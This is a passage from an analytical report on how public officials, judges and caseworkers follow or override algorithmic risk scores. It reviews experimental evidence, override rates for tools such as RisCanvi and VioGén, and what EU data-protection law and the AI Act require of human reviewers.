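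The model had the same influence whatever the defendant's race when it predicted a lower risk than people did unaided. When it predicted a higher risk, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. In those cases, seeing the score raised people's predictions by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.076). A test that treats every prediction as independent gives a p-value of 0.003, but predictions by the same person are not independent.

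Participants also raised the risk above the score more often for Black defendants (30 percent) than for white defendants (22 percent), and lowered it less often (29 percent versus 37 percent). Race no longer made a significant difference to these changes once Green and Chen accounted for other facts about the defendants. Participants were raising the risk for people with long criminal records, which the model had already counted, and Black defendants had longer records on average.

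Caseworkers could easily make the same mistake. A screener who reads a parent's long file and decides the score is too low may be counting the file twice. Overriding the score for this reason would look like careful use of the records, and it would most affect whichever group has the longest records.

*Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) contrasts Green and Chen's findings on race with those of Dressel and Farid, who also used Mechanical Turk but found that a defendant's race did not affect people's predictions.

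### Deciding first, explanations and feedback

The larger experiment, which Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, describe in full, compared several ways of presenting a score. It had 1,156 participants predicting what defendants would do and 732 predicting whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each judged 40 cases. Besides a group with no score and a group that simply saw it, there were four variations:

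- The answer form already had the model's prediction filled in, and participants could change it.
- Participants made their own prediction, then saw the score and answered again.
- The score came with a list of the facts that had pushed it notably up or down.
- Participants saw the score, answered, and then learned what had really happened.

The table gives average rewards, using the same formula as before, for the conditions that differed significantly from simply seeing the score.

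| | Defendants | Gap closed | Loans | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0% | 0.757 | 0% |
| Score shown | 0.774 | 46% | 0.802 | 68% |
| Own prediction first, then the score | 0.782 | 60% | 0.813 | 82% |
| Score shown, outcome revealed afterwards | 0.751 | 1% | 0.779 | 33% |
| The model alone | 0.803 | 100% | 0.823 | 100% |

Participants did best when they gave a first answer before seeing each case's score, though not because they became better at catching the model's mistakes. Their first answers already averaged 0.772 for defendants and 0.799 for loans, which accounts for at least two thirds of the improvement over people who never saw a score. They had apparently learned from earlier cases what the model tended to predict, and seeing the current case's score then improved their answers a little more.

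Much of what participants learned may have been to avoid extreme answers. In the sample, 32 percent of defendants broke the terms of their release and 26 percent of borrowers defaulted. Someone who ignored every profile and answered 30 percent each time would have earned about 0.78 on defendants and 0.81 on loans, slightly more than the average participant who was just shown the score. This doesn't mean that participants couldn't tell people apart, because a constant answer earns that much without helping a judge choose between two defendants. But part of their apparent failure to use the score well was probably a failure to give sensible percentages, and a caseworker choosing between two actions never has to give one.

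The same habit explains why learning the outcomes did harm. Before any feedback, participants copied the model's prediction for 43 percent of defendants. After the first outcome, that fell to an average of 26 percent, and predictions of 0 percent became much more common. Participants had seen that a defendant either broke the rules or did not, and they began to predict as if they could know which. Allegheny County plans to give screeners individual feedback on their overrides, and learning the outcomes of single cases could have a similar effect there. Feedback on groups of cases, such as how many of 50 families with closed reports later needed help, might avoid this effect, but Green and Chen did not test that.

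Explanations did not make predictions more accurate. For loans, people who got explanations relied more on the score when it was closer to the outcome. This was the only one of the ten combinations with that result. For defendants, people who got the same kind of explanation relied more on the score when it was further from the outcome.

Filling in the answer in advance made no significant difference compared with just showing the score. This is weak evidence about defaults in public agencies, because a participant could change the answer with a click, while an Allegheny screener has to persuade a supervisor.

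Racial differences appeared in every condition and were smallest when people gave their own answer before seeing the score. In that condition, average departures from the score for Black and white defendants differed by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when people simply saw the score. The racial difference in the score's influence fell even more, but Green and Chen measured influence in this condition from each person's first answer, so the measure would not capture any bias already in that answer.

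### Officials and advice they disagree with

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen ran an experiment with police officers to test two competing expectations about officials, automation bias and confirmation bias. Confirmation bias here means trusting advice because it matches what one already thinks.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found little automation bias in three earlier studies. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance, together with other evidence that contradicted it. Those who got the prediction from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than those who got it from a human expert. In the second study, participants were readier to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This selective adherence was about as strong with human advice as with algorithmic advice. The third study, with Dutch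 civil servants, did not find the same selective adherence, so the evidence for it is mixed.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen sent a survey to about 400 Dutch police officers and used answers from 124 of them. The officers read up to three scenarios, about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, which gave 294 responses in all. In each scenario, they chose one of two places to intercept the suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one of them.

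Interviews with other officers had shown which place most police would choose. For cash-machine robberies, the obvious place was near the motorway, because the robbers usually escape that way in a fast car. The system randomly recommended either the obvious place or the other one to each participant. Half of the versions added a short explanation, such as that robbers often flee by motorway.

Officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7.

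| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against usual police judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matching usual police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Advice that matched professional judgement raised trust by about 0.38 points (p = 0.003). Explanations raised it by about 0.13 points, which was not significant. Selten and colleagues conclude that professional judgement matters far more than explanations, but the margin of error for explanations extends to 0.40 points, so their effect could be as large as that of matching advice. The explanations were also only a sentence or two long.

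Each extra point of trust in the advice was associated with about 28 percent higher odds that an officer followed it. An increase of 0.38 points would therefore raise the odds by about 10 percent, enough to move an even chance of following the advice to 52 percent. This effect through trust is slight, though matching advice may also have affected choices in ways that the trust rating missed.

It is also unclear whether the officers were biased. Suppose an officer and a system each pick the better of two places 80 percent of the time, independently of each other. They are right 94 percent of the time when they agree, but each has only an even chance of being right when they disagree. The officer would then be correct to trust matching advice more. Whether this also protects people from bad advice depends on how good the officer's own judgement is. The experiment could not test for that protection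 because neither location was objectively wrong.

### Oversight of a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested more directly whether reviewers correct bias. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Some got recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from a generic one that discriminated.

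The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in decisions but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the results for the Commission, concludes that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

The professionals followed the advice at equal rates, but they may still have thought about it. Discrimination is often visible only as a pattern across many decisions, and a single recommendation to reject a woman may look reasonable. The Danish child-protection score had the same problem with age. Finding such a pattern requires comparing the system's advice across groups, which is a job for an auditor rather than for the person deciding one application.

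The fair system only partly succeeded, though it should have reduced both kinds of bias if the professionals had simply accepted its advice. They seem to have kept enough discretion to undo some of the correction, as Selten and colleagues feared would happen when officials with biased views use an unbiased tool.

### Judges deciding real cases

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, even though judges have training, decide real cases and may face public criticism for a mistake.

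The researchers had to estimate how often detained defendants would have misbehaved if released in order to learn how the algorithm would have done alone. They used the method that Rambjer later adapted for Swedish caseworkers, which extends the pattern among stricter and more lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. The estimate depends on the pattern continuing beyond the most lenient judge.

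*Man and machine* (2026) reports on 62 judges, so the 10 percent who beat the algorithm were about six people. They seem to have made better use of facts outside the algorithm. Adding these facts to a statistical model improved its predictions of the successful judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the other judges' decisions. The successful judges were also less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. Evidence from about six judges is only suggestive, but it fits the evidence from Allegheny County, where screeners made up for low scores by using the call and the records.

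De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a Maryland study that used human errors in preparing sentencing recommendations. In their account, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. Allegheny's screeners did the reverse, compensating mainly for scores that were too low. Neither kind of error is always harder to catch, and which ones officials correct may depend on what they were already inclined to do.

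Judges also use scores unevenly. *Man and machine* includes Stevenson and Doleac (2024) among the studies that found frequent overrides. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia were systematically lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. Youth usually raises a predicted risk of reoffending, but many judges see it as a reason for leniency. A judge who discounts a young defendant's high score may therefore accept the prediction but object to punishing someone for being young. Green and Chen note in their review of earlier work that judges in Broward County, Florida, were harsher on Black defendants than on white ones when a score crossed into a higher category, a disparity that is much harder to defend.

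*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports preliminary results from a randomised trial of a pretrial score, the Public Safety Assessment, that involved only one judge. Giving the judge the score had little overall effect on decisions. It may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but it had no substantial effect on racial differences. The analysis also suggests that the score's recommendations were too severe unless missed court dates and new crimes are treated as very harmful, so a judge who overrode them by releasing people might have been right.

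### How far the experiments apply to casework

Grimon and Mills, who ran the Colorado field trial, doubt that results from online experiments carry over to complex social policy. Some differences between the experiments and casework make reviewers look worse than they would be at work. Mechanical Turk participants had no caller, colleague or original file to consult. They also predicted a single outcome, while a caseworker has to weigh that outcome against the downsides of acting.

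That second difference matters because a score can change how people weigh outcomes as well as how they predict them. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of a talk on experiments by Green and Chen, reports that participants who saw risk scores became more averse to risk. A caseworker might predict more accurately with a score and still investigate too many families, because the score keeps drawing attention to danger.

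Other differences make reviewers look better in experiments than they might at work. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's studies, participants received the contradictory evidence along with the prediction. At a job centre, the evidence against a score may be in an attachment to an old file, and a caseworker with ten more cases that afternoon may never open it. Automation bias often involves not looking for contradictory evidence, so an experiment that gives people the evidence will tend to underestimate the bias.

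The findings probably apply best to officials who have only the score and the data behind it, and least to someone who has just spoken to the family. Officials at the Dutch tax authority, who did not know why a childcare claim had been flagged, were in a worse position to correct the model than Green and Chen's participants.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Explanations did not improve predictions in Green and Chen's experiment or significantly raise trust in the Dutch one. Selten and colleagues cite one study in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes and another in which they persuaded people to follow wrong advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Facebook's news feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct.

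An explanation is most likely to help when it shows a caseworker something they can check. In Allegheny County, for example, a list of inputs might have revealed the missing family histories. But if a list shows that a defendant's age and past arrests raised the score, and both are recorded correctly, it gives the reviewer no reason to think the score is wrong.

Having reviewers decide before they see the advice has the best experimental support, but child-protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado, already worked that way and rarely changed their minds in front of colleagues. Participants in Green and Chen's experiment revised a number in private and earned more for accuracy. An agency could have each person privately record a view before the score appears and discuss the case afterwards, though none of these studies tested this.

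Laboratory research summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people who expect to answer for their decisions show less automation bias. Time pressure and complex tasks seem to increase it. The effect of accountability depends largely on what staff have to answer for. Having to justify every decision gives a caseworker a reason to examine the file, whereas a rule that requires justification only for disagreement, as in Poland, makes it easier to agree. Albright's finding that a recommendation may protect a judge from blame suggests that accountability for bad outcomes could also increase deference.

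The evidence on training is thin. Green and Chen treated immediate feedback as a form of training, and it made people perform worse. Repeated exposure to the score helped. Participants who decided before seeing it got better at predicting defendants' behaviour over their 40 cases, but the exposure taught them to judge cases more as the model does. A caseworker who is supposed to catch the model's errors needs to learn what it leaves out. For instance, the Colorado teams in Grimon and Mills's trial knew that their score did not include the new allegation.

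Giving staff some control over a good tool's output can make them less likely to ignore it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which this control reduced algorithm aversion, and people were willing to give up some accuracy to have it. Such control could increase the use of a score without improving anyone's ability to correct it.

### When a person and a machine beat the better of the two

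On average, participants did not outperform the model in any of Green and Chen's conditions. An earlier study compared lay people's predictions with those of COMPAS, a commercial score for reoffending. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the two sets of predictions differed systematically, but that the study's researchers could not use the differences to make better predictions. Frequent disagreement between two sources of advice does not mean that either contains useful information missing from the other.

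Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of many experiments to see when a person and an AI system together outperform the better of the two alone. On average, the combination did worse. It tended to do better when the person alone was more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. The latter result is a problem for public agencies, which often buy a score because they believe it predicts better than their staff.

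A caseworker may predict worse than the score overall and still judge some cases better, so an average of this kind can hide exceptions. Grimon and Mills consider their results consistent with the meta-analysis, and point out that the workers in their trial had information the algorithm lacked and understood what went into the score. Green and Chen's explanations gave participants some of that understanding but no additional facts about the defendant, and the participants' predictions did not improve.

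## How often staff override, and what moves the rate

In Catalonia's prisons, staff reportedly change about 1 percent of the risk levels a computer assigns, while Swedish caseworkers rejected more than half of their tool's recommendations to put someone on a programme. Two of the lowest known rates come from Spain, but the evidence for both is limited.

### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Catalonia's prison service has used a score called RisCanvi since 2009. It estimates several risks for each prisoner, including violence inside prison, breaking the terms of leave, and reoffending after release. A short version uses 10 factors and rates risk as low or high, while the full version uses 43 and adds a medium level. Psychologists, lawyers and social workers fill in the factors, normally every six months. About a hundred "validators" then decide whether the resulting level fits the prisoner, according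 to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

The override rate comes from one official, Jordi Camps, the prison service's head of rehabilitation. *RisCanvi* (Pascual, 2021), an article in El País, reports his figure that staff change the level in only 1 percent of cases. Camps told AlgorithmWatch that the validators agree with the algorithm in 95 percent of cases, "if not more". The two figures are compatible, but neither comes with a count of cases, so the true rate could be anything up to about 5 percent.

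Staff can accept a risk level without being bound by it. A high-risk prisoner may still get leave, perhaps for a shorter time or with an electronic tag, and *Las Juntas de Tratamiento en prisión* (2025) reports that the prison boards that decide on leave have considerable discretion. Staff could therefore change almost no levels and still often decide against what the levels suggest. But an uncorrected level can do damage later. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, reports that prosecutors give medium and high levels great weight when courts review the boards' decisions.

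The score appears to be wrong much more often than staff change it. An official audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), compared the risk levels of prisoners released in 2015 with their returns to prison over the next five years. The full version had rated as high risk 28 percent of those who returned for a violent crime and 10 percent of those who did not. About 7 percent returned for such a crime. Among 1,000 prisoners, then, roughly 50 who returned for a violent crime would not have been rated high risk, and roughly 90 who did not would have been. Many of these 140 errors were unforeseeable, but if staff changed 1 percent of the levels, they could have corrected at most 10.

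### VioGén and domestic violence in Spain

Police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form with 35 indicators, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, from no appreciable risk to extreme. The level determines her protection, which ranges from advice and emergency numbers to a permanent guard. Martínez Garay explains that under the 2019 protocol, officers could raise the level but not lower it.

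The figure usually cited is that officers leave VioGén's risk level unchanged 95 percent of the time. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes it from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. A New York Times investigation, republished as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), attributed the same figure to officials. The officials may have counted again or repeated the earlier figure. Spain has since changed the rules through the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción nº 1/2025 de la SES* (2025), so the figure may not describe the current system.

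Some evidence supports leaving low risk levels unchanged. In an early study of 407 cases that Martínez Garay describes, the software rated 211 women as having no appreciable risk, and three of them reported new violence within three months. An officer who raised some of those levels at random would have been right about once in 70 times. But some women do not report new violence, and the interior ministry's later figures show higher rates, with about 8 percent of women at the lowest level and 14 percent at the next reporting further harm. The Star reports that 55 of 98 murdered women in a judicial review had been at one of those two levels.

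These figures do not show whether the officers had grounds to raise the level. Juan Jose Medina, a criminologist, says in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* that "we don't have good answers" about how police use the tool.

In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, for homicide risk, that automatically raises some low levels. This could reduce overrides without making officers any less careful, because the software now makes some of the corrections itself.

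### IPIC and immigration enforcement

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for immigration action. The tool's training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and cases under the settlement scheme for EU citizens. According to Privacy International, a campaign group, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one.

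The Home Office told the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Both accounts can be true, since accepting saves an official work even when there is no target. According to Computer Weekly, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and another tool in August 2025. Without a rejection rate, we cannot tell whether the rule affects many decisions.

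### The rates side by side

| Tool | What counts as an override | Period | Rate | Did overrides help? | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny, first version | Closing a report labelled "mandatory" | Aug 2016–Dec 2017 | 34% | Unclear | De-Arteaga and colleagues |
| Allegheny, later version | Not investigating a child labelled high-risk | From Oct 2019 | 18% | Unclear | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince |
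| Allegheny, later version | Investigating a child labelled low-risk | From Oct 2019 | 19% | About one in six led to services or a link to an existing case | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince |
| Polish profiling | Choosing another profile | 2014–2019 | Under 4% | Unknown | Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska |
| Swedish profiling | Choosing a programme over independent search | 2022 | 9.3% | Not on average | Rambjer |
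| Swedish profiling | Choosing independent search over a programme | 2022 | 53.7% | Not on average | Rambjer |
| RisCanvi | Changing the calculated level | Reported in 2021 | About 1%, at most 5% | Unknown | Jordi Camps, prison official |
| VioGén | Changing the calculated level | 2014 or earlier | About 5% | Unknown | Zurita Bayona |

The table omits the Colorado and Danish tools because they made no recommendations that staff could override. Rambjer's conclusion about whether overrides helped applies to the two Swedish rows combined.

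Override rates vary partly because studies count different things. Canada's prison service also uses a score, the custody rating scale, which matches the prisoner's final security level in 75 percent of cases, according to testimony on openparliament.ca, a record of parliamentary proceedings. This figure compares the score with a decision about the prisoner, while the Catalan figure counts only changes to the score itself. That difference is part of why Canadian staff look far more independent than Catalan staff.

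### The cost of disagreeing

The best comparison comes from Sweden, where the same caseworkers used the same tool under three different rules. When an override needed a committee's approval, nobody made one. When it needed a recorded reason, caseworkers overrode the tool 68 percent of the time. When they could choose freely, they replaced intensive support with independent search 74 percent of the time, but did the reverse only 9 percent.

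So requiring burdensome approval may stop overrides altogether, while requiring a reason seems to affect the override rate less than the tool's recommendation does. The comparison can't show that the rules caused the difference, because the agency did not assign them at random and caseworkers may have treated the committee rule as a ban.

Poland also required staff to give reasons only when they disagreed, and they rarely overrode the system. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval to close its highest-scoring reports, but staff still closed many. Green and Chen tested pre-filled answers in a randomized experiment, but disagreeing took their participants almost no effort. These findings don't show how much IPIC's rule reduces rejections.

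### Information the tool lacks

The three tools with the lowest override rates, RisCanvi, VioGén and the Polish questionnaire, all rely heavily on answers that staff enter themselves. Staff more often override the Allegheny and Swedish tools, which rely mostly on existing records. This comparison covers only five systems, but the difference is plausibly due to whether staff can enter their concerns into the tool. A Spanish officer who hears something alarming can often record it as one of the 35 indicators, while an Allegheny screener who hears it on the phone cannot add it to the score and has to override the score instead.

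The best evidence that missing information causes staff to depart from a score comes from Allegheny's software fault, because the fault changed the scores without changing what screeners could learn about the family. In Sweden, staff made many overrides to apply eligibility rules that the tool did not include.

Override rates may also be low for tools that use staff answers because staff can adjust their answers instead of overriding the result. Two police officers told Martínez Garay's team that nearly every indicator on the VioGén form requires the officer's own judgement, such as whether a man's jealousy is excessive. An officer who expects the risk level to be too low can raise it by choosing the higher-risk answer when in doubt.

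In a RisCanvi formula that Dribia Data Research published, a single answer can change a prisoner's risk level. For violence inside prison, the short version subtracts 3 points if the prisoner is serving a sentence. It adds 3 for a history of violence, 3 for behaviour problems in prison, 3 for problems with drugs or alcohol, and 2 for lack of money. The cut-off for high risk is 5. A sentenced prisoner with a violent past and no money has 2 points, which is a low level. If a psychologist decides that his drinking counts as a problem, he has 5 points and his level becomes high. The log would contain no override, whether the psychologist judged his drinking honestly or chose the answer to get a high level. There is no evidence that Catalan staff choose answers to get a particular level, but Polish caseworkers did make adjustments of this kind.

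### Time and blame

Lack of time should make people accept a score more readily, and laboratory experiments support this. The evidence from real casework is weaker. Eticas cites a suggestion that Spanish officers question VioGén less when their workload rises, but gives no measurements. RisCanvi is evidence against it, since staff change hardly any risk levels even though a full assessment includes an interview and 43 factors. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, based on two years of observation at an American agency, found that tools can take up caseworkers' time, because caseworkers have to repair problems the tools cause.

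Fear of blame could raise or lower the override rate. Albright's natural experiment gives causal evidence that recommendations change bail decisions, but it did not directly test whether protection from blame was the reason. Martínez Cristóbal (2026) argues that automation bias and institutional pressure to be cautious lead Spanish professionals to set aside their own judgement when using VioGén and RisCanvi.

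Caution does not seem to be the main motive for overrides, since staff do not consistently favour more protection or control. In Canada, staff gave Black prisoners a lower security level than the score indicated in 16 percent of cases and a higher one in 9 percent. Allegheny's staff overrode the high-risk and low-risk labels at almost the same rate. Spanish officers could override only towards more protection and rarely did so, though raising a level also gives the police more work, which may offset some of the pressure to be careful.

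### Judging first, deciding together and gaining experience

People who make a judgement before seeing a score may defend it afterwards, as the Douglas County teams seemed to, but Danish social workers changed about a fifth of their ratings after seeing the score. Neither study compared judging before seeing the score with judging after. Green and Chen's randomised test measured how accurate lay people were, so it does not show whether officials would override more often if they judged first.

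Override rates show no consistent relationship with whether staff decide alone or in groups. RisCanvi, which involves a team and a validator, has the lowest rate. Polish caseworkers usually decided alone and also rarely overrode the algorithm, while Swedish caseworkers, who met jobseekers alone, overrode theirs more often. No trial has assigned the same cases to individuals and groups, and these systems differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of deciding in a group.

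Experience has at most a small effect on how often staff override, in the available data. Allegheny's junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior ones, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Snow found no link between years of experience and how practitioners used a tool, though a sample of 13 could easily miss one. The apparent fall in overrides of Allegheny's high-risk default could be due to changes in the tool and the county's policies rather than in its staff.

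### Ignoring, deferring and combining

Snow interviewed children's services practitioners at four sites in the United States and Britain, covering three different tools. Nine combined the tool with their own judgement, five ignored it and one deferred to it; two people are counted in two groups. Staff at two of the sites were not yet using the tool routinely, so their answers partly described what they expected to do.

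Practitioners who combined the tool's output with their own judgment generally understood the tool, accepted that people make mistakes, and saw some benefit in using it. They had often been able to suggest changes to it, and its results mostly matched their expectations. Those who ignored it tended to report the opposite. One practitioner complained repeatedly about out-of-date records and stopped relying on the tool, while a colleague who joined a project to improve the records kept using it. This suggests that staff may be less likely to ignore a tool if their complaints are addressed. But the interviews cannot show whether these views and experiences led people to use the tool or resulted from using it, since someone who ignores a tool has little reason to learn how it works.

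Combining the two did not guarantee good judgement, since seven of the nine also showed signs of bias. In one invented case, the tool rated a boy low risk, but practitioners were asked to imagine that a week earlier they had closed an almost identical case in which the child was being abused. Several said this would make them more cautious. An agency's override rate could therefore jump after a tragedy even if neither the tool nor the new cases had changed.

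Caseworkers who ignore a tool do not necessarily have a high override rate. One practitioner said she would never drop a case because of a low score. Even if she decided every case without looking at the score, any decision that happened to match it would not count as an override.

### Telling vigilance from neglect

A more useful measure is how often staff override wrong recommendations compared with right ones. In the invented three-team example at the start, Team A overrode 40 percent of the wrong recommendations and about 1 percent of the right ones, while Team B overrode 20 percent of both. The team that approved everything would have a rate of zero for both, however good the tool was.

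Allegheny is the only system in the table with anything close to this comparison. Staff there overrode mistaken "mandatory" labels somewhat more often than "mandatory" labels in general, which may reflect vigilance, but very few labels were mistaken. Sweden's 54 percent rate for programme recommendations probably reflects both vigilance, such as applying the eligibility rules, and neglect, such as letting people decline help they needed.

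To make this comparison elsewhere, an agency would need someone who had not seen the score to reassess a random sample of cases. Spain has a partial version of this, in which a judge can ask forensic staff to reassess a woman's risk more thoroughly than the police did. But the forensic staff also use VioGén's form, and Martínez Garay counted only 117 such assessments in the year to March 2022. Judges in the Valencia region said they asked for one mainly when they had serious doubts, the violence was habitual or the risk level was already high, so these cases provide little evidence about the low risk levels that officers left unchanged.

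## When human involvement counts in law

How often staff depart from a tool's recommendations can also affect whether an agency may lawfully use it. European data-protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. Agencies usually argue that a caseworker makes the final decision, so courts and regulators have to judge whether the caseworker's involvement was real.

### The SCHUFA judgment

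Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a welfare benefit has such effects. The right works as a ban, so it applies even if nobody complains. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. In each case the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

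The leading case is *Case C-634/21* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on credit scores produced by SCHUFA, a German company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers decided whom to lend to.

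The data-protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU held that calculating the credit score was itself an automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone, and a computer had done the calculation. The effect on applicants was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The score therefore played a "determining role", even though the lender formally decided.

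The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the court had counted only the lender's refusal as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have done so because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment does not ban scoring, since one of the exceptions may apply. It also depends heavily on a finding about how banks behaved, which the CJEU took from the Wiesbaden court. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. If banks had often lent to people with low scores, the result could have been different.

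A public agency that runs its own score can explain both the score and the decision, so the gap that worried the CJEU may not arise. The argument about a determining role could still apply. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reads the judgment as covering a score that in effect determines the decision because a bank almost always follows it.

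### One agency at 1 percent, another at 35

Suppose two agencies each use a score to recommend approval or refusal for each of 10,000 benefit applications. Staff override the recommendation in 1 percent of cases at Agency A and 35 percent at Agency B.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Score recommends refusal | 200 | 1,000 |
| Of these, staff approve | 100 | 0 |
| Score recommends approval | 9,800 | 9,000 |
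| Of these, staff refuse | 0 | 3,500 |
| Departures from the score | 1% | 35% |
| Refused after a bad score | 50% | 100% |

An applicant with a bad score would have a better case against Agency B, even though Agency A looks like the rubber-stamping one, because the finding in SCHUFA concerned what happened to people with bad scores. Half of those applicants still get the benefit at Agency A, but none do at Agency B, where staff depart from the score only to refuse people it favoured. These invented figures are extreme. If Agency A's departures were spread evenly, it would refuse 99 percent of people with bad scores, much as the German banks did.

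A court would also need to know why staff agreed with the score, because they may have read every file and found that the score was right. A jump in the refusal rate at the cut-off would suggest that the score was driving decisions in close cases. Rambjer looked for such a jump in Sweden and did not find one.

Agency A would probably have to produce this evidence itself, because the GDPR makes organisations responsible for showing that they comply. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes early advice from the ICO, the UK regulator, that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. A low override rate is therefore a reason to ask for records, but it does not prove that the decisions were solely automated.

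The timing of the review also matters, because the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises that an official must step in after the computer's choice and before its consequences for the person. Selection for an ordinary, light check usually has no significant consequences, so an official can review the case afterwards. But a greater chance of serious consequences can itself count as significant, and so can storing the risk flag or sharing it with other departments. By that reasoning, a welfare investigator who clears someone only after searching their home may have intervened too late.

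Finally, the court would have to ask whether a statute allows the agency to automate the decision. If a statute does so and includes proper safeguards, the 1 percent agency may be acting lawfully even if its staff contribute nothing.

### What regulators expect of a reviewer

European guidelines on Article 22 state that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, turns these criteria into practical questions for agencies. The answers depend on the kind of decision, and the document is not a checklist.

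Authority has to exist in practice as well as on paper. In one of the draft's examples, a manager sees that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee but has not been told how to correct it in the system. Reviewers may also be reluctant to intervene if their organisation is very hierarchical or punishes mistakes harshly. Sweden's committee rule for some overrides is the kind of obstacle that concerns the regulator.

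A competent reviewer could make the decision without the tool and understands at least in general how it works. Under the 2024 advice, which is stricter, the official should know how the automated process works and how it affects the final decision. Staff at the 35 percent agency might fail that test if they override the score so often because they do not understand it.

Reviewers also need access to the data and room to look beyond it. A fraud model might flag an empty address field, while a person could find out that the claimant's address is secret for their protection. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer has no room to consider such facts. Giving reviewers more data does not always help, because few people can make sense of hundreds of inputs, but they can also learn very little from a bare score of 0.5.

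The draft sets no minimum time per case but treats daily targets as a warning sign. It also suggests that agencies should sometimes have reviewers decide before they see the algorithm's output, and should mix in randomly chosen cases the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers cannot simply trust the selection.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision-making* reports that some organisations consider meaningful intervention impossible if an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes. This slightly overstates the problem, since an official can visit an applicant and establish the facts without understanding the model. But the objection is fair when a reviewer must approve or reject a score with no other information.

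The regulator published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final version still requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

### The AI Act and automation bias

A nominal reviewer may help an agency avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, but generally not the EU's AI Act of 2024, which covers tools that advise officials as well as tools that decide. Its Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The Act also requires agencies to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

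Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The requirement is modest, and there is little evidence that awareness alone helps officials catch errors.

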